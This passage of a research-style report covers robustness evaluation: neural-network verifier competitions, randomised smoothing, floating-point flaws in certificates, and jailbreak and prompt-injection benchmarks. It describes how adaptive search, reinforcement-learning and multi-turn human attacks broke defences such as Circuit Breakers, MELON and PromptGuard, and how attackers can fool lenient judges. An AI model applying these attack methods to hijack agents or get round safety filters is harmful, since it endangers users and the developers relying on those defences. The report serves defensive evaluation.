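| Instances | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Proved safe | 1,493 (55.3%) | 1,982 (58.8%) |
| Proved unsafe by a counterexample | 1,082 (40.1%) | 1,182 (35.0%) |
| Unsolved | 124 (4.6%) | 209 (6.2%) |

The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, so the larger unsolved share doesn't mean the tool got worse. Nearly a third of the 2026 instances come from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those instances. It left 9.1% of the others unsolved.

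The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on the largest, the image classifier VGG16, though some properties in that benchmark let the attacker change only one pixel. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 instances, compared with 125 the year before. Those instances allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255, but the benchmark's designers had already removed images that a strong attack could break or a simple relaxation could certify.

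SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. It runs a PGD attack and then tries linear relaxations without branching. It proved 544 instances safe, just over a quarter as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, although its attack found 1,007 valid counterexamples compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, proved 1,947 instances safe and had no wrong answers. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

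Verifiers can also give both lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to make proofs easier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255, the tool certified 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%, so robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the network, the range was 60.28% to 74.61%. With changes of up to 8/255, the first design had a narrower range, 35.49% to 36.83%, but it labelled only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly.

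### Wrong answers from verifiers

The 2026 tools gave 1,135 answers on the main track that the organisers marked as incorrect or missing a counterexample. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 of them, and its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, and five other tools 28 between them. The totals don't distinguish false proofs of safety from counterexamples that failed the check, and only false proofs understate risk. α,β-CROWN's single wrong answer must have been a rejected counterexample, because no tool found a valid counterexample for that instance and the organisers accept any claimed proof that nobody refutes.

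This scoring rule can also hide false proofs. The tool ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer instances were safe, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove, although ACT finished tenth overall. ACT may handle transformers unusually well, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The benchmark can't show which, because its designers removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. A separate benchmark avoids this problem by turning 3SAT formulas with known answers into networks, and α,β-CROWN answered all 100 of its instances correctly.

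Kaulen and colleagues found that the 2025 error count depended heavily on how they treated rounding. When they required a counterexample to violate the property exactly, the tools had 62 wrong answers. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number rose to 495. All 433 additional errors were claims that a network was safe, and 382 of them came from SobolBox. This tool samples inputs, runs an optimiser from the most promising ones, and declares the network safe if the most extreme outputs it finds satisfy the property. The competition counted the result of this search as a proof, though SobolBox's developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

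The other 51 came from four tools, including NNV, which for some networks uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees. Some of the 51 may not have been mistakes. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance can turn a safe instance into an unsafe one, so a proof that is correct for the original property can still lose points. In 2026 they therefore penalised a proof only if somebody found a counterexample that needed no tolerance.

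### Randomised smoothing

Branch-and-bound needs access to every weight and becomes very slow on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a modified classifier. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the network gives this label to a noisy copy with probability p. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old one, so p can't fall too far. At worst it becomes

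Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The label keeps its majority while this value is above one half, so the certificate covers every change with r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The defender has to estimate p from samples, and so uses a lower bound on p that holds with a stated confidence. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 100 noisy copies that all receive the same label certify a distance of 0.75, 1,000 certify 1.23, and 100,000 certify 1.9. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that researchers usually require at least 99.9% confidence. Even at that level, a tester who certified 10,000 images might expect up to ten false certificates. Sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically certify only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

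Smoothing reduces accuracy because the network has to recognise noisy images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula for the certified distance in 2019. In their ImageNet tests, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 44%. At the lower noise level they certified 49% of images to a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in an image, would move each value by about a third of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

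### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Many verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. In 2021, Jia and Rinard exploited this difference to find images that broke a network's robustness, even though that robustness had been certified by a complete verifier, meaning one meant to settle every case exactly.

The order of operations can also change the result. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store a number that large precisely enough to keep the extra 1. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. A network could use a sum like this to detect which order a machine uses, then behave well on some machines and badly on others.

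Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect features such as the order and precision of operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Some verifiers accounted for rounding in their own calculations, but only to bound the network's ideal output correctly. Bounding the deployed network's output is a different problem, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation.

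Rounding can also make the certifier's own calculations wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with two weights. For an input x, the network scores one class at tx and the other at −tx, where t is a tiny positive number. The label changes when x crosses zero, so an input of 0.001 is safe only against changes smaller than 0.001. A certifier based on slope limits should find this by dividing the gap between the scores, 2t × 0.001, by the slope of that gap, 2t. But an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues rounded the slope limit to 0, which would imply that no change could alter the label. The new certifier gives a safe limit of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹², and its developers have machine-checked proofs that it works correctly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same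 problem for deployed networks.

These examples use networks that somebody designed to fail. In an honestly trained network, rounding probably matters mainly for inputs where two classes have almost equal scores, and a developer could allow for it by requiring a slightly larger gap between the scores. A buyer who receives a network and its certificate from an untrusted supplier has more reason to worry.

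### Attacks outside the certificate

A correct certificate can still understate risk if its threat model is too narrow. One VNN-COMP benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether an indoor robot still recognises objects when its camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances safe, but the movements tested are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than those of a real robot's camera.

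Mangal and colleagues defend certification while accepting much of this criticism. They consider ℓp threat models, which limit the size of a change by a measure such as Euclidean distance or the largest change to any pixel. They concede that real attackers needn't respect these limits and that few can control every pixel. In their view, resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. This is a good reason to take counterexamples seriously, but a proof for a narrow threat model gives no guarantee about the rest of a broader one.

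Their second argument is that certificates end the cycle of researchers publishing defences and others breaking them. This is true for the certified images and changes, unless the proof or its implementation has an error. For new images, the developer has to run the certifier on each input as it arrives and decline to answer when the check fails.

Mangal and colleagues also dispute the belief that robustness must reduce accuracy. They argue that if images with different labels are always far enough apart, some classifier is accurate, robust and easy to certify. But knowing that such a classifier exists isn't enough to train one, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition were still much less accurate than ordinary ones. Mangal and colleagues consider building slope limits into training the most promising approach, and recommend it. Leino's earlier certifier, the one with the rounding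 error, uses this approach.

### Certificates for language models

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 includes no model that generates text. Its closest benchmark, safeNLP, uses two small classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the classifier's input is only 30 numbers.

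The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence by altering characters, changing words and rephrasing the whole sentence. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the variants' embeddings and asked whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere inside it. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, proving 418 safe and finding counterexamples in the other 662. However, a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and the embedding of a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

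Chen and colleagues' certificate for a randomised safety detector applies directly to prompts and covered 6.41 replaced tokens on average. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker can replace six tokens in a 100-token prompt in about 10³⁹ ways, far fewer than the 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens. Attackers can also rewrite the whole prompt or spread a request over several messages. Even for the prompts it covers, the certificate applies only to the detector's decision, not to what the language model would write if a harmful prompt got through.

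## Fixed attack suites for language models compared with adaptive attackers

Certificates for language models cover so few changes that developers mostly test the models with attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks, and defences against them, on benchmarks that combine a list of harmful requests, a set of attacks that disguise or reframe those requests, and a judge that labels each reply as harmful or not. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of replies labelled harmful.

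### How a jailbreak benchmark works

AdvBench is an early list of about 500 harmful instructions. Its source paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), counts an attack as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The list is repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of its entries are requests for bomb-making instructions, so a model's behaviour on this topic determines nearly 5% of its score.

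Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 harmful behaviours in *HarmBench* and used them to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. To calculate an attack's success rate, they count each prompt it produces as a separate test case.

Small details of the procedure can change this rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the model's replies could shift it by up to 30% when the judge only looked for certain phrases, so HarmBench fixes the length. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant that counts a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds, so allowing more attempts raises the rate.

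StrongREJECT, the benchmark from Souly and colleagues, has 313 requests with answers that a judge can check against known facts. Its judge gives a graded score instead of a yes or no:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A rambling reply that scores 0.5 for being specific and 0 for being convincing gets 0.25, instead of the 1 it would get from a judge that checks only for refusals.

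Some suites send the same stored prompts to every model. Others, including HarmBench, also store programs that can tailor new prompts to each model, but nobody has redesigned these programs for the defence under test.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) is the largest retest of language-model defences so far. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

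Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks. Others protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email. The 12 defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
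- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that block suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

For each defence, the team chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. All the attacks repeatedly propose prompts, observe how the system responds, and revise the most promising attempts. In the search attack, one language model revised earlier attempts while another graded them, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better attacks, using 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The team used a gradient attack, which needs the model's weights, only on RPO. They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

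The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also evaded Data Sentinel every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars, but the search attack reached 96%.

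The table shows results for the other seven defences on 80 AgentDojo cases. The "stored" columns give the success rate of a fixed attack text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
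| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added PromptGuard to that model and measured a 0% attack success rate might credit PromptGuard, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases with or without it. The 81% figure for Protect AI doesn't show that the detector made the attack more successful, because its figures leave out some cases. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

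The human competition showed that even the search results are only lower bounds on risk. People and the search attack both tried 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%, missing nine. Part of the difference comes from the number of attackers, since many people tried each combination and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

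The competition also shows that a defence can lower the average risk much more than the worst case. On one task, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. That would stop most casual attackers, but a determined one could still succeed.

### Weak search and attacks that predate the defence

A fixed suite can underestimate risk because its attacks came from a weak search or because they predate the defence. Nasr and colleagues' results on the MELON defence give a rough idea of how much each contributes. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the stored attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without being told how MELON worked, and 95% with full knowledge of it. In this case, better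 search added 53 percentage points and knowledge of the defence added 19.

Knowledge of the defence mattered more in some tests by Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and their adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the 100 cases against every defence. They also tested an optimised attack, prepared without considering the defence, against two of the eight: a perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks like gibberish, and a defence that rewords incoming text to disrupt hidden commands.

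| Defence and agent | Attack optimised without the defence | Attack optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording, Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording, Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from gradient attacks with full access to the model, so the attacks in the left-hand column were poorly suited to these defences rather than weak in general. Similarly, a detector trained to recognise prompt injections flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna-7B and 10% on Llama3-8B.

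Training a model against a stored attack can make that attack even less informative, as happened when developers of image classifiers tuned defences against their own tests. HarmBench's creators trained a model called R2D2 to resist one gradient attack. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, an ICLR paper, reports that a random search for prompt endings jailbroke R2D2 on every request, as judged by GPT-4.

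### Attacks that take more than one message

In 2024 most automated attacks sent a single message, although people usually talk to chatbots over several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a Scale AI study, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers hold whole conversations with defended models. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 HarmBench requests, with at most 30 minutes per tester. An attack counted only if both a human reviewer and a GPT-4o judge marked it successful.

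| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

All three defences retrain the same small model, Llama 3 8B. The human testers did better than the automated attacks, even though two of the six attacks could use the model's weights and the testers could not see them. But the testers could use human ingenuity and send several messages, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Some of the difference is coverage error, because the automated suite left out conversations, and some is probably search error, because the automated attacks missed single messages that would have worked. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of rates.

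*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, provides a more controlled comparison. In its benchmark, a language model attacks an agent in 21 scenarios, for example by trying to extract a password or get a forged review score accepted. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the agent's response after each one, while the agent remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

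If Jain and colleagues had stopped after the first round, they would have reported success rates of 0% against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (Their conference abstract gives slightly different figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rates were still rising at the 15th round, so a longer contest would probably have found more failures.

More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing between them. To check for this, Jain and colleagues repeated three scenarios with an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the agent's replies. With a limit of 15 attempts, it failed in all 36 contests, while an attacker that had the same limit but could see this history won 13 of 36. So in these scenarios, the attacker succeeded by learning from the replies.

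They also tested successful attacks as a stored suite, saving the messages from 62 successful contests and replaying each sequence three times against each model. The saved attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. A developer who tests a new model with attacks that broke a different one may therefore see a low success rate even if fresh attacks would succeed.

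The benchmark's design probably enlarges the difference between one round and 15. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development partly so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, and a random selection of real tasks might show a smaller difference. Serious weaknesses in particular scenarios also don't show up in the overall rates. Opus had the lowest overall rate, but in one scenario it gave away a session secret in 9 of 15 contests, and in 30 of 60 when the scenario was rerun.

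### When the judge is wrong

High success rates can also come from a lenient judge. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 replies to jailbreaks on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), then compared the scores from several automatic judges with those ratings. A judge that checked only for refusals scored replies 0.48 too high on average. HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT's were each about 0.01 too high, while OpenAI's moderation tool was 0.16 too low.

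Many of the overrated replies were useless to an attacker. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic was enough to jailbreak GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more compliant. To test this, they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

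Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger effect in 2026. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored by a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% when scored by a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria. For one of the three models they tested, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

Adaptive attacks could make this problem worse, because an attacker that gets feedback from a judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues saw this during training, when their attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,442 human-checked samples, concludes that much of the apparent success of some popular attacks comes from judges' mistakes.

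However, scoring error is unlikely to explain the main adaptive results. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Zhan and colleagues measured whether the agent tried to use the attacker's chosen tool, which is much easier to judge than whether an essay is harmful. StrongREJECT's results also show high risk despite its stricter judge. The best single jailbreak scored 0.74 on GPT-4o, but an attacker who could choose the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have averaged 0.95. The 0.95 is probably slightly inflated, because choosing the highest of 37 scores also favours replies that the judge overrated.

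Judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human votes on 596 replies. HarmBench's specialised classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful, so it would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. They rarely raised false alarms, so the worst of them would report at most about seven successes for every 100 real ones. Adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful reply changed these three judges' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

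Scoring errors can be most common on the most dangerous topics. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its automatic scoring agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 attempts, but missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks, compared with 11.4% of the successful cybersecurity ones. The human labellers weren't biologists, so they could check only whether an answer was specific and consistent, not whether it would work.

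A defence can also look perfect because it uses the same judge that scores the test. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe a developer who filters a model's output with that judge. The filter blocks everything the judge classifies as harmful, so the measured attack success rate is zero even if the judge misses harmful outputs.

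### What attackers can afford

Another objection is that adaptive tests assume attackers with unrealistic resources. Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers full access to the model and the defence, and Nasr and colleagues let theirs see the detectors' confidence scores. The Nasr team also assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. A customer attacking a commercial chatbot usually has none of these advantages and may lose the account after a few suspicious messages.

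Successful attacks often needed only a modest number of attempts, though. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The Scale AI testers had only a chat window, and their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Many attackers could make that many queries or spend that much time.

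A provider can still make repeated attacks harder by keeping track of them. In a separate experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the agent had no memory of earlier rounds, but in 31% when it did. The rate fell to 15% when the attacker also had instructions written for a continuing conversation, so those instructions didn't help it overcome the agent's memory.

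A threat model should include any limit on attempts. If a provider can reliably stop anyone after ten attempts, the relevant worst case is over ten attempts, and a test with 800 attempts may overstate the risk. But the provider must show that the limit works against people who open new accounts or practise on a similar model elsewhere.

### Cheap comparisons over time

Fixed suites are cheap and easy to repeat. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 StrongREJECT requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. If a developer runs the same suite on every new version of a model, a sudden rise in the attacks' success rate is a useful warning. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because earlier papers used at least nine different test procedures, which made their results almost impossible to compare.

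Adaptive tests are harder to standardise. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that wraps a request in a fictional story and one that repeatedly rewrites it. The rewriting attack led 64% to 32% under their original settings. When they gave the story attack five attempts instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the story attack led 66% to 16%. Stored and adaptive attacks may also be tested on different cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that had done well on stored attacks. But it tested the stored attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that it describes as vulnerable, so the true difference may be smaller.

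A fixed suite can also rank defences wrongly. In the Scale AI study, human testers broke the CYGNET defence on 70.4% of requests and RR on 51.7%, although CYGNET had looked stronger against automated attacks. CYGNET's automated results came from its developers' own tests, which makes this reversal less certain. A suite can't rank defences when its attack success rate is 0% against all of them, as happened with AgentDojo's stored attack on GPT-5 Mini.

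Testers can use both stored and newly generated attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections, sometimes has a lower success rate than the stored attack, mostly against weak defences that a blunt command can already beat. Its search starts from stored attacks but can't return them unchanged. A real attacker could use a stored attack or a new one, so taking the more successful of the two for each target gives a higher lower bound on the risk than either method alone.

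## What a test with no failures rules out

AgentDojo's stored attack failed in all 80 cases against GPT-5 Mini, while a search attack succeeded in 75%. The 80 failures rule out a high success rate only for the stored attack. A short calculation gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after a test in which every attack fails.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every trial fails independently with the same probability p. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run is very unlikely, so the tester can reject every value of p that would make its probability less than 5%. The highest value left is the solution of

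(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 80 AgentDojo cases give a bound of 3.7%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all has a failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If a service received a million similar requests a day, a rate just under that limit would mean about 5,700 failures daily.

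The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Tests often miss failure rates lower than the bound. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

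### Test-driving autonomous cars

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to autonomous cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

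Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the same formula, that record ruled out only death rates more than about 210 times the human rate. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would support a human-level injury rate.

Measuring a low failure rate takes even longer than bounding it. To estimate a human-level death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

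The calculation assumes that neither the car nor how people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A major software update could therefore make earlier miles much weaker evidence about the current car.

### Random samples of operating conditions

Control engineers use a similar argument when they can't check every combination of uncertain parameters. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived how many random samples the argument needs. Suppose an engineer draws combinations at random and records the worst result. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the worst 1% of combinations, so the chance that N draws all miss them is 0.99^N, which falls just below 1% at N = 459. After 459 draws, the engineer can be 99% confident that at most 1% of combinations are worse than the worst one drawn.

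The test needs 459 samples whether there are two parameters or 200, whereas the grid in the earlier worked example needed about 10²⁰ points for ten settings. The 460 and 6,910 random samples in the controller-tuning program described earlier are close to the numbers the formula gives for 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases fail and 99.9% confidence that fewer than 0.1% do.

However, the result puts no limit on how bad the remaining 1% can be. If the peak in the worked example were 0.001 wide instead of 0.04, 459 random samples would miss it about 63% of the time, and the tester would report a worst loss of 0.2 instead of 0.9. At most 1% of cases would be worse than the reported loss whether the peak reached 0.9 or 900. Estimating the peak's height from the sample requires further assumptions about how losses are distributed above the largest one observed.

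The meaning of "1% of cases" also depends on how the engineer samples the cases. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu make a worst-case argument for the uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal-sized parts of the box of allowed parameters. But uniform samples rarely land near any particular corner of a box with many parameters. With ten parameters, the region where all ten are in the upper half of their ranges takes up less than 0.1% of the box, and 459 samples would miss it about 64% of the time. A corner check would test the box's corner in that region directly, and checking every corner would take 1,024 evaluations.

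An engineer who used the samples to choose the design can't count them as an independent test, because the design already fits them. A method called the scenario approach corrects for this by requiring more samples when there are more design variables to adjust. For a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also the global one, ten design variables raise the requirement from 459 samples to about 1,900. Engineers can also test the finished design on fresh samples.

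### How far a clean benchmark should change a belief

Kaur instead asks how far a clean result should shift an evaluator between two specific failure rates. Suppose a model fails either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The chance of no failures in 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, and the evaluator multiplies the odds of the higher rate by this ratio. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to only 44%.

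The rarer the failure, the less a clean result changes the odds between one possible failure rate and another half as high. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as an example of the largest feasible test. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from a test of that size can't halve the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of weapons assistance is this rare, since the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

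Benchmarks are much more informative about common harms. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean prompts shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. The table gives the number of independent clean prompts needed at different rates, calculated with Kaur's formulas. The odds in the last three rows compare each rate with half that rate.

| Aim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
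|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean run at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far a test should reduce the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the test to cut those odds a hundredfold.

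Kaur also argues that a benchmark run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a run with one. On a logarithmic scale, a clean run of 520 prompts carries about 1.4 times as much evidence against a 1% failure rate as a run with one failure. Both results are evidence of a lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. When a single failure would be unacceptable, however, observing one matters far more than its effect on the estimated rate.

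### Where the assumptions fail

Benchmark prompts are seldom independent. AdvBench's 24 requests for bomb-making instructions provide less information than 24 unrelated requests, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Suppose the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. A standard approximation is that n prompts are worth

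n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the bound after a clean run rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Variation between responses to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to four of them. Kaur points out that Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell from the published count how often an individual response was harmful. One of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half its responses. A test that sampled one response per prompt would have missed that failure about half the time.

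A judge that misses harmful replies also weakens the bound. The worst judge in one comparison described earlier caught 6% of them. If that judge found no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 9.6%.

The test prompts may also differ from those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This difference matters more for claims about ordinary use than for claims about attacks, since a benchmark can be unlike everyday conversation and still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

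Kaur counts an adaptive attack as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. A second trial would need someone to start again without using anything the first expert learned. If 20 such trials all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next one's chance of success is still 14%. A failed attack is also weaker evidence of safety if the same method rarely succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable, and developers rarely report that success rate.

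### Anthropic's bug bounty and public challenge

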